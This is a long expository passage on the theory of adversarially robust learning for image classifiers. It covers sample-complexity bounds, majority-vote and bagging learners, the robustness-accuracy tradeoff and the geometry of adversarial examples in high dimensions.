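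The VC dimension stays at 1 for every m. To shatter two points, the class would need one classifier that outputs 0 on both and another that outputs 0 on only the first. But each point is a blind spot of at most one classifier.

This construction defeats a learner with m examples, but not one with many more. To defeat every learner, Montasser and colleagues placed a version for each m in its own region of the space and combined all the classifiers into one class. Each classifier outputs 0 on every photograph outside its own region, so it doesn't help the learner there, and v is still 1.

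Robust ERM finds a classifier with no robust errors on the training data. Because it is a proper learner, it fails on this class, and for every sample size there is a distribution on which its robust error remains large. Adversarial training had shown a similar gap between training and test images on CIFAR-10, which partly motivated the work. But the class is artificial, and the paper leaves open whether any realistic class of neural networks has this problem.

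The construction also suggests a solution, which is to combine classifiers by majority vote. Among any three of the classifiers for the same m, at most one is wrong at any point near the photographs, so the majority is right at every such point. This vote is not a member of the class, so only an improper learner can output it.

### Learning by majority vote

The second theorem in the 2019 paper generalizes this idea, showing that some improper learner succeeds for every class with finite v and every perturbation set. The learner runs robust ERM on every small group of training examples, with a group size proportional to v, and pools the resulting classifiers. It then uses boosting, which picks classifiers from the pool one at a time, each time giving more weight to the perturbed training inputs that earlier choices got wrong. It stops when the majority vote is right on every permitted perturbation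 of every training example, then drops as many of the chosen classifiers as it can.

The guarantee comes from the small number of training examples that determine the final vote. Suppose a learner can rebuild its classifier from k of the m training examples, and this classifier has no robust errors on the training data. There are at most mᵏ ways to choose the k examples, so the counting argument for a finite class applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is at most

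(k·ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

For the boosted vote, k is of order v·v*, where v* is the dual VC dimension. The dual swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers, so v* is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. For half-spaces v* is proportional to v, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. If v = 10, v* can be 2,047, which raises the bound on the number of examples about two-thousandfold. Nobody knew whether robust learning needed that much data or whether a better proof would give a lower bound.

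Robust learning is also sometimes possible when v is infinite. The class of all possible classifiers has infinite v, but if an adversary can move an input anywhere, only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and one example is enough to choose between them. In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) therefore looked for a dimension that depends on both the class and the perturbation sets, and is finite exactly when robust learning is possible.

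The researchers considered all data sets of n examples that some classifier in the class labels robustly. Two data sets conflict if they differ in only one example, and the two versions of that example have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. An adversary can then present an input from the overlap, and no answer is right in both cases. A learner is in effect a rule for resolving these conflicts, and the new dimension measures how many errors remain under the best rule. The researchers conjectured that this dimension is at most a constant times v.

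The same paper shows that robust learning can depend on having the perturbation sets of inputs outside the training data. Its example has many pairs of inputs, one with label 1 and one with label 0, and an ambiguous input between the two members of each pair. For each pair, a coin toss decides which member the adversary can turn into the ambiguous input. The classifiers in the class agree on the pairs but label the ambiguous inputs in every possible way, so v is infinite. A learner given all the perturbation sets can label every ambiguous input correctly without any training data. But if it is given only those of its training examples, as in adversarial training, it has to guess for every pair it hasn't seen, and its robust error can be at least 1/6 for any number of examples.

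### Allowing a little slack

Another group tried to avoid the exponential bound by relaxing the goal. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022), the learner must withstand changes of up to ρ, but is compared with the best classifier in the class for a slightly larger radius, such as 1.1ρ. This makes little difference in practice, since the exact value of ρ is usually arbitrary.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a simple method for this setting. If a perfect classifier exists for the larger radius, the learner runs robust ERM once with that radius. To label an input z, it takes the resulting classifier's majority answer over a small ball around z, here of radius 0.1ρ. An isolated misclassified point has no volume, so it doesn't affect the majority.

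The number of examples this method needs grows roughly linearly with v, and it also grows with d. The method outputs a smoothed copy of a classifier in the class, and this copy is not itself in the class. Ashtiani and colleagues proved that some classes with v = 1 have no proper robust learner even with tolerance, so a general method must sometimes output a classifier from outside the class.

### Robust learning needs no more examples in the worst case

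The exponential bound fell in August 2026. Montasser proved that if some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, about (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, which is the same formula as for ordinary learning. This also confirmed the 2022 conjecture and removed the dependence on d and on the amount of slack from the tolerant bounds. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri, who had worked independently, published a different proof that also covers classes with no perfectly robust classifier. If the best robust error in the class is R, their learner's robust error is at most

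R + C·( √(R·(v + log(1/δ))/m) + (v + log(1/δ))/m )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a fixed constant. If R = 0, only the last term remains. For larger R, the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε², as in ordinary learning. No learner can improve on these rates for all perturbation sets, since an adversary who can't change anything is a permitted case, and robust learning is then ordinary learning.

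Both papers use bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example with probability 1/2, so each subset contains about half of the data, and run robust ERM on the subset. The idealized version does this for all 2ᵐ subsets of the m training examples.

The proof for R = 0 bounds the number of leave-one-out mistakes. Suppose some classifier in the class has no robust errors on a set of m examples. For each example i, the proof builds the vote from the other m − 1 and checks whether an adversary can fool it on example i. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the adversary succeeds on at most 60v of the m examples, however large m is. In a random sample, the left-out example is equivalent to a new test example, so the expected robust error after m − 1 training examples is at most 60v/m.

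For each of the q failures, let zᵢ be one perturbed input on which the vote without example i is wrong. That vote uses the 2^(m−1) parts that don't contain example i, and at least half of these, or a quarter of all 2ᵐ parts, produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. So a part's classifier is wrong, on average, at no fewer than q/4 of the q inputs. For the average to be this high, at least 1/16 of the parts must have classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more of the inputs.

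All the classifiers come from a class of VC dimension v, so by Sauer's lemma they produce at most M = (eq/v)ᵛ different patterns of mistakes on q inputs when q is larger than v. Among the parts whose classifiers make at least q/5 mistakes, at least 2ᵐ/(16M) must therefore share the same pattern.

But such a pattern can't occur that often. Robust ERM is right on every permitted perturbation of the examples it was trained on, so if a part's classifier is wrong at zᵢ, the part doesn't contain example i. All the parts with the same pattern must therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples. A series of coin tosses does this with probability at most 2^(−q/5), so there are at most 2^(m−q/5) such parts. Comparing the two counts gives

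2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)ᵛ.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q is large enough. For v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. For any v, the same comparison rules out every q above 60v.

The proof fixes one perturbed input for each example before counting, so it needs Sauer's lemma only to count ordinary labelings of q inputs. It doesn't use the adversarial VC dimension, which can be infinite. This works because the classifiers vote, so the adversary has to find a single input at which about half of them are wrong, rather than one that fools a particular classifier.

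This argument bounds the expected robust error. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, the learner repeats the procedure on the first t examples for many values of t and takes a majority of the resulting votes. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the learner also uses held-out data to choose the share of votes required for label 1.

The same counting argument shows when a proper learner can succeed. For some classes there is a number k such that, given any collection of classifiers from the class, some classifier in the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. Hanneke and Shaeiri replaced the vote with this classifier and showed that about (k·v·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. The 2019 class has no such k, because a vote among its classifiers can correct every blind spot by as large a margin as we like, while every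 single classifier in the class still has blind spots.

### How many times must the learner run robust ERM?

Training a classifier on all 2ᵐ parts is infeasible, but a random selection of them is enough. Montasser's version uses on the order of v* + log(1/δ) runs of robust ERM, each on examples drawn at random with replacement. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. The 2019 method needed on the order of mᵛ runs, or about 10³⁰ for v = 10 and a thousand examples.

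The number of calls to robust ERM therefore depends on the dual VC dimension v*, but the number of examples no longer does. For some classes, the dependence on v* is unavoidable. Montasser built classes with VC dimension v and v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 for which any learner that calls robust ERM fewer than v* times can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, however many examples it has. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three ERM classifiers is enough to reach the optimal rate.

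To see why, suppose robust ERM has returned fewer than v* classifiers, none of them the perfectly robust one. Split them into two groups of at most 2ᵛ − 1 each. The hard class always has an input p on which only the classifiers in the first group answer 0, and an input r on which only those in the second group answer 1. On both inputs, then, the first group answers 0 and the second answers 1, so the learner can't use the returned classifiers to tell p from r. The perfectly robust classifier, which is in neither group, labels p as 1 and r as 0. The construction shuffles the inputs to hide which is which, and the adversary presents p when the true label is 1 and r when it is 0, so the learner can do little better than guess.

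This lower bound applies to specially constructed classes. The 2018 result shows that a single run is enough for half-spaces, with slightly more data. Needing many runs would be a problem for neural networks, because one run of adversarial training already takes a lot of computation, but nobody has shown that neural networks need many runs.

### Why the Gaussian model still needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, standard learning can succeed with one example while robust learning needs about √d. This doesn't contradict the 2026 theorems, because they compare each kind of learning on its own worst distribution.

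| Examples for an error below 1% | d = 10,000 | d = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, Gaussian model | 1 | 1 |
| Robust learning by averaging, Gaussian model | about 10 | about 500 |
| Ordinary learning of half-spaces, worst distribution | at least 31,250 | at least 312 million |

The last row comes from the classical lower bound and assumes 99% confidence. It grows in proportion to d, faster than the number of examples needed for the Gaussian classes, which is constant for ordinary learning and grows as √d for robust learning. On the hardest distributions, ordinary learning already needs so many examples that robustness increases the number by at most a constant factor.

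Hanneke and Shaeiri's claim that robustness has no additional "distribution-free statistical cost" concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution. Photographs follow one particular kind of distribution, and the theorem doesn't establish how many more of them a robust classifier needs. The experiments in which robust accuracy took far more images than standard accuracy are still better evidence on that question.

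### What the guarantees assume

The theorems guarantee a robust error close to the best in the class. If every classifier in the class has a robust error of at least 40%, a learner that reaches 41% satisfies the guarantee.

The designer must also know the perturbation set in advance, a requirement that Ashtiani and colleagues consider unrealistic. A classifier trained to withstand pixel changes of up to ρ has no guarantee against, say, a small rotation, which can change many pixels by more than ρ.

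The results also depend on the usual definition with fixed labels, in which a perturbed input keeps the original input's label. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves that robust learning can need exponentially many examples in d if the classifier's answer on a perturbed input must instead match that input's own true label. This happens, for example, for half-spaces with Gaussian inputs when an adversary can change each input by a small fraction of its length. In high dimensions, even a tiny region of errors is then within reach of almost every input, so the learner has to make its standard error exponentially small. This doesn't contradict the 2026 bounds, because with fixed labels even the true half-space has a large robust error here, and the learner only has to come close to the lowest robust error in the class.

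All the 2026 algorithms assume that the learner can solve robust ERM exactly. Adversarial training only approximates a solution, and for some problems finding a robust classifier may be computationally infeasible even with enough data. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed that a learner can instead learn robustly by repeatedly calling an ordinary, non-robust learning algorithm. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of permitted perturbations, and they proved that this growth is unavoidable. If each value in a 224 by 224 colour image may move by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, there are up to 17^150,528 perturbations, a number whose logarithm is in the hundreds of thousands.

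The theorems don't conflict with the failure of the twelve-network ensemble that Goodfellow and colleagues tested in 2014, because the proof requires every voter to withstand all permitted attacks on its own training examples, and those networks had only ordinary training. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying the vote with adversarially trained networks, which might reduce robust overfitting.

Even with perfect robust ERM, the bound 60v/m would be useless for networks of the usual size. It depends on v/m, the same ratio that probably made the classical VC bound useless for the small MNIST network in the split-data test, so replacing 60 with a smaller constant would not make it useful.

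## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying unaltered photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured this drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). With ordinary training, their network reached 92.20% accuracy on unaltered images.

| ρ | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
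|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

At ρ = 8/255, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. When the researchers trained on equal parts unaltered and adversarial images, they recovered about five of those points but lost more than four points of robust accuracy. On MNIST, adversarial training did not lower standard accuracy at ρ = 0.1 and lowered it by about two points at ρ = 0.3.

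Tsipras and colleagues argued that a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation for robust classifiers' loss of accuracy, because for some problems no classifier is both very accurate and robust, however much data the learner has.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The proof uses a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of the input equals y with probability q and −y otherwise. Each remaining feature is ηy plus standard normal noise, where η is a small number.

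Suppose q = 0.95, η = 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the signal at 0.03, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, so any classifier that does much better must rely on the weak ones.

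An adversary with ρ = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves the mean of each from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the weak features look exactly like those of an ordinary input with the opposite label. A classifier that averages them is then right only 0.13% of the time. The change is small compared with the noise in each weak feature and far too small to flip the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

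The theorem says that if ρ is at least 2η, every classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − ε has a robust accuracy of at most

ε·q/(1 − q).

Take 10,000 unaltered inputs and suppose, for simplicity, that the weak features together always point to the right label. The strong feature disagrees with them only on the 500 inputs where it is wrong. After the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label, so the strong feature disagrees with them only on the 9,500 inputs where it is right.

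The classifier can't distinguish a disagreement caused by the attack from a natural one, because the altered weak features have exactly the distribution of the other class. If it follows the strong feature in a share s of the disagreements, it misclassifies 500s unaltered inputs and correctly classifies 9,500s altered ones. The ratio is 19 correct altered inputs per mistake on an unaltered one, which equals q/(1 − q). Overruling both kinds of feature when they agree would yield far fewer correct altered inputs per mistake.

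A classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 99% makes at most 100 mistakes on 10,000 unaltered inputs. It therefore gets at most 1,900 of the altered inputs right, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. The limit rises to 76% at a standard accuracy of 96%, and to 95% at a standard accuracy of 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this last limit.

This limit applies to every possible classifier, including the one with the lowest standard error. By contrast, for the two Gaussian classes that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the ideal weights θ are both accurate and robust, and only a lack of data prevents the learner from finding them.

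The model of Tsipras and colleagues also better explains why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Each weak feature correlates with the label in the same direction in every training set, so classifiers trained on separate data share the same weakness, much like the networks in the 2013 split-data test.

Accuracy in this model still depends on the training method. Tsipras and colleagues proved that with a slightly larger η, and q at most 0.975, an ordinary SVM has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature, so its standard and robust accuracy both equal q. For q = 0.95, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by about five points and raises robust accuracy by about 94 points.

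To see whether real data behave this way, the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. After ordinary training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. After adversarial training, it used only pixels whose correlation was above a threshold. Ordinary training on a few of the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier than adversarial training on all the pixels.

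### Mistakes and near misses

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided robust error into two parts:

robust error = standard error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an adversary can push across its boundary. The equation holds for every classifier, because when an adversary succeeds on an input, the classifier either already mislabeled it or labeled it correctly but close to the boundary. In the example with 10,000 weak features, averaging those features gives a standard error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.74%. Using only the strong feature gives a standard error of 5% and a boundary error of zero.

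Zhang and colleagues also gave an example in which the two kinds of accuracy conflict. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between stripes of width ρ. The perfect classifier has a standard error of zero but a robust error of 100%, because the adversary can move every input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures. However, the conflict arises only because the robust error compares the answer with the original input's label, even though the adversary has changed the true label by moving the input. A tiny change to a photograph doesn't change its true label.

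The division led to a training method called TRADES, which minimizes the average of

loss(f(x), y) + c · max over z in U(x) of loss(f(z), f(x)).

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalizes the network for changing its answer within the perturbation set, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. Zhang and colleagues varied c while holding ρ at 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST.

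| c | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, standard | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing c from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 24 points and lowered standard accuracy by almost 10. With a larger network and c = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% standard and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

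These figures show a tradeoff within one training method. The equation doesn't require a tradeoff, since both terms on the right can be zero at once. Whether both can be zero for photographs depends on what photographs contain.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

If photographs resemble the model with many weak features, they should contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) called these patterns non-robust features and ran an experiment to test whether networks use them.

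They define a feature as any function g that assigns a number to each input, with an average of zero. A feature is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average, and robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary replaces each x with the member of U(x) that makes y·g smallest. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

The main experiment had four steps:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
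2. Take each training image, for example a dog, choose another class, for example "cat", and perturb the image slightly until the network gives that answer.
3. Label the altered image "cat". To a person it is a photograph of a dog with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, again in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, under which every dog might be labeled a "cat". The fixed rule makes the test harder, because a network that learned from the visible content of these images would call real dogs "cats". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs sorted into broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

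| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The other column is harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that Tsipras and colleagues list for this collection are kinds of dog. If all 203 categories have the same number of test images, always answering "dog" would score 58%.

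The CIFAR-10 results are surprising because a person would learn nothing useful from these training sets. The perturbations that made the first network label images "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. Quirks of one training sample would not help a new network classify new images, so the results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples only exploit such quirks.

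Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea to study transfer. They trained networks of five designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that then classified normal test images most accurately were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often when trained on ordinary images instead. We would expect this if attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features.

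They also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented it nearly the same way as the training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with good standard accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the new network had almost no robustness. So robustness depends on the training data as well as the training method, although building the robust data set required a robust network.

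Tsipras and colleagues had found other signs that robust networks use different features. When they attacked adversarially trained networks with perturbations much larger than those used in training, the altered images often looked to people like members of another class. When they attacked ordinary networks the same way, the altered images looked like noisy copies of the originals.

### Bugs, features or both?

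Several replies published in the journal Distill in August 2019 discussed the result. One concern was that the perturbations might also have slightly altered robust features, and that the new network learned from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that leaked robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of accuracy when the new class is chosen at random. Leakage can't easily explain the result when a fixed rule determines the new class, because the robust features then mostly indicate the wrong class.

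*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raised another objection, that the experiment might be a form of distillation, in which one network learns by copying another's answers. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the new network wasn't copying the old one's weights, since the two could have different designs. They added that if it was copying the old network's features, this was what they had hypothesized, since those features worked on real images.

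In the most important reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and training on them did not produce a good classifier. These examples exploit errors peculiar to one network, which he called "bugs". Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and that non-robust features are not the only source of adversarial examples. They also pointed out that his result supports their account of transfer, since the examples without useful features didn't transfer. The result also weakens the distillation objection, because it shows that a network can't learn to classify real images from just any inputs labelled by another network.

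Removing every bug of this kind would therefore not make a network robust if it still relied on non-robust features. Removing those features might not be enough either.

"Useful" also has a narrow meaning here, namely that a feature correlates with the labels in one data set. The experiments measured this by training classifiers on labelled images. A pattern could pass this test and still have little value for other tasks, such as learning from images without labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, credit one comment with illustrating that robust models succeed at other tasks, but this is evidence for the value of robust features rather than non-robust ones.

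*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks how to judge such features, and accepts that they are more than noise in one training set. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did better than chance on most images, so at least some of what networks respond to may be visible to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another. On that account, the weakness comes at least partly from how a network stores what it learns, not only from the data.

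A robust classifier need not be less accurate, even if photographs are full of non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem that many classifiers solve perfectly. Ordinary training finds one that isn't robust, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A network may rely on non-robust features because they are available, even when it could do equally well without them. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies only when the robust features alone are not good enough.

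### Are the classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that the tradeoff is not necessary for standard image collections. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. If every such distance is greater than 2ρ, the perturbation sets of images from different classes don't overlap.

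| Data | Usual ρ | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by 2ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger in all four collections.

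Yang and colleagues then proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change of less than r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an adversary moves an image x by less than r, the result z is less than r from x's class. It is more than r from every other class, because those are at least 2r from x. The classifier therefore gives z the same label as x.

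This classifier needs to know every possible image of each class, so nobody can build it from a finite training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular images, while the theorem covers all images that could occur. They argue that images of different classes that lie very close together must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

The model with 10,000 weak features shows a gap in this argument. In a sample of 50,000 examples from it, any two with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, because there are so many noisy features. That is over 30 times 2ρ, a wider separation than in any of the four image collections. Yet no classifier for this model is both very accurate and robust on new examples. Yang and colleagues are right that the model's two classes overlap, because normally distributed noise has no upper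 limit. But the overlap wouldn't be visible in a sample of realistic size, so the separation they measured in photographs can't rule out a similar problem there.

Human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers usually choose perturbations too small for people to notice, so a person is an accurate classifier that these perturbations don't affect. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and noted that on some benchmarks people are less accurate than the best networks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that robustness is compatible with high accuracy, but not necessarily with the highest accuracy a network can reach.

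### How much of the loss comes from training?

Yang and colleagues also found, as Schmidt and colleagues had, that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 worked much better on training images than on new ones. Robust accuracy fell from about 93% on training images to 43.51% on test images, and standard accuracy fell from 99.84% to 83.51%.

They then added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The best standard accuracy with ordinary training was 96.66%. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES also improved both, but by less. Since a change in training improved both kinds of accuracy, the original networks had not reached the limit of what any classifier can do.

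Raghunathan and colleagues explained how adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists and all the training labels are right. In their example, the learner predicts a number instead of a label. Suppose the correct prediction for an input (x₁, x₂, x₃) is always x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner sees one training input, (0, 0, 1), whose correct value is 1. Many sets of weights fit this input, and the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, which is (0, 0, 1).

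Now we add a second input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (½, ½, 1). The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to ½, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to ½. If x₁ has a variance of 1 in fresh data and x₂ has a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, so adding a correct training example has made the predictions worse. A third input, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all the weights and reduce the error to zero.

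Similarly, many settings of a large neural network's weights fit the training data, and the training method determines which one the network ends up with. The perturbed images in adversarial training can lead to a setting that is less accurate on other images. If this is the cause, the loss of accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did when they trained networks on increasing numbers of labelled CIFAR-10 images.

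Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were very few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added more. This looks like the opposite of the earlier finding, but both can be right. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a concurrent theoretical result in which the loss of standard accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero if the adversary is weak, but remains however much data is added if the adversary is strong enough to change the true answer.

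Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, which also raises robust accuracy, reduced the loss of standard accuracy from adversarial training but didn't eliminate it. With the original CIFAR-10 training set, standard accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a difference of 7.9 points. With the extra images, the figures were 96.4% and 91.8%, a difference of 4.6 points.

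Robustness to other kinds of perturbation may not reduce standard accuracy at all. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. At each training step, they used the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

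### Limits on all classifiers and limits of current training

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues and the stripes example of Zhang and colleagues apply to all classifiers, but only on particular artificial distributions. Raghunathan and colleagues also mention the possibility that an accurate and robust classifier exists but the learner's class of classifiers is too simple to contain it. They consider this unlikely for deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels.

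The accuracy losses measured on photographs all come from particular networks and training methods, and better training has reduced them. The robust network that Wang and colleagues trained on generated images in 2023 had a standard accuracy of 93.25% on CIFAR-10, about three points below the 96.4% that Raghunathan and colleagues report for ordinary training with extra photographs. The two networks differ in more than their robustness, so this gap is only a rough measure of the accuracy still lost to robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalize well, and stresses the amount of training data.

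*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still treats the conflict between robustness and accuracy as a practical problem. It attributes the conflict to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training data but break when conditions change. Methods that discourage shortcuts often lower accuracy on data like the training data, where the shortcuts help. The paper proposes training networks to rely on features that cause the label, which should stay predictive in new conditions. It is about changed environments rather than tiny perturbations, but its reasoning is close to that of Tsipras and colleagues. In both cases, a classifier that stops using an unreliable feature loses accuracy only if the remaining features can't replace it.

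For photographs, nobody has established how much accuracy non-robust features add for a network that already makes the best possible use of the robust ones. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues show that non-robust features can predict labels well by themselves, but they don't measure this added accuracy. A remaining accuracy gap of a few points between standard and robust classifiers could be unavoidable, or better training methods could reduce it.

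## Are such errors unavoidable in high dimensions or for practical algorithms?

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers have adversarial examples. A robust classifier may not exist. Finding one may take too much data, or too much computation. Or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

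Several groups have tried to prove that adversarial examples have a general cause that better training can't easily remove. Their theorems concern the geometry of high-dimensional space, the limits of efficient algorithms and the number of parameters a network needs.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a simple classification problem. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. Checking whether the point's distance from the centre is above 1.15 solves the problem perfectly, and an adversary would have to move a point by at least 0.15 to defeat this rule.

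The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They attacked it with a gradient method that moved each point only along its own sphere, so the correct label never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

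In the one-dimensional example with 50 bad intervals, the errors were close to every input because they were spread evenly. On a high-dimensional sphere, a single compact patch of errors is close to nearly every point. The squares of a point's d coordinates add to 1, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√d, or 0.045 for d = 500. Almost the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction we call "up".

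Suppose the errors form a cap at the top of the sphere, covering 1% of its surface. Heights on the sphere are approximately normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.045, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The cap therefore starts at a height of 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10. A typical point has a height near zero, so it is only about 0.10 from the cap. On a sphere in three dimensions, the average distance to such a cap is about 1.4 along the surface.

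Mathematicians call this phenomenon concentration of measure. A classical theorem shows that, among all sets that cover the same share of the sphere, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ.

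| Share of the sphere misclassified | Largest average distance, d = 500 | Largest average distance, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 | 0.017 |

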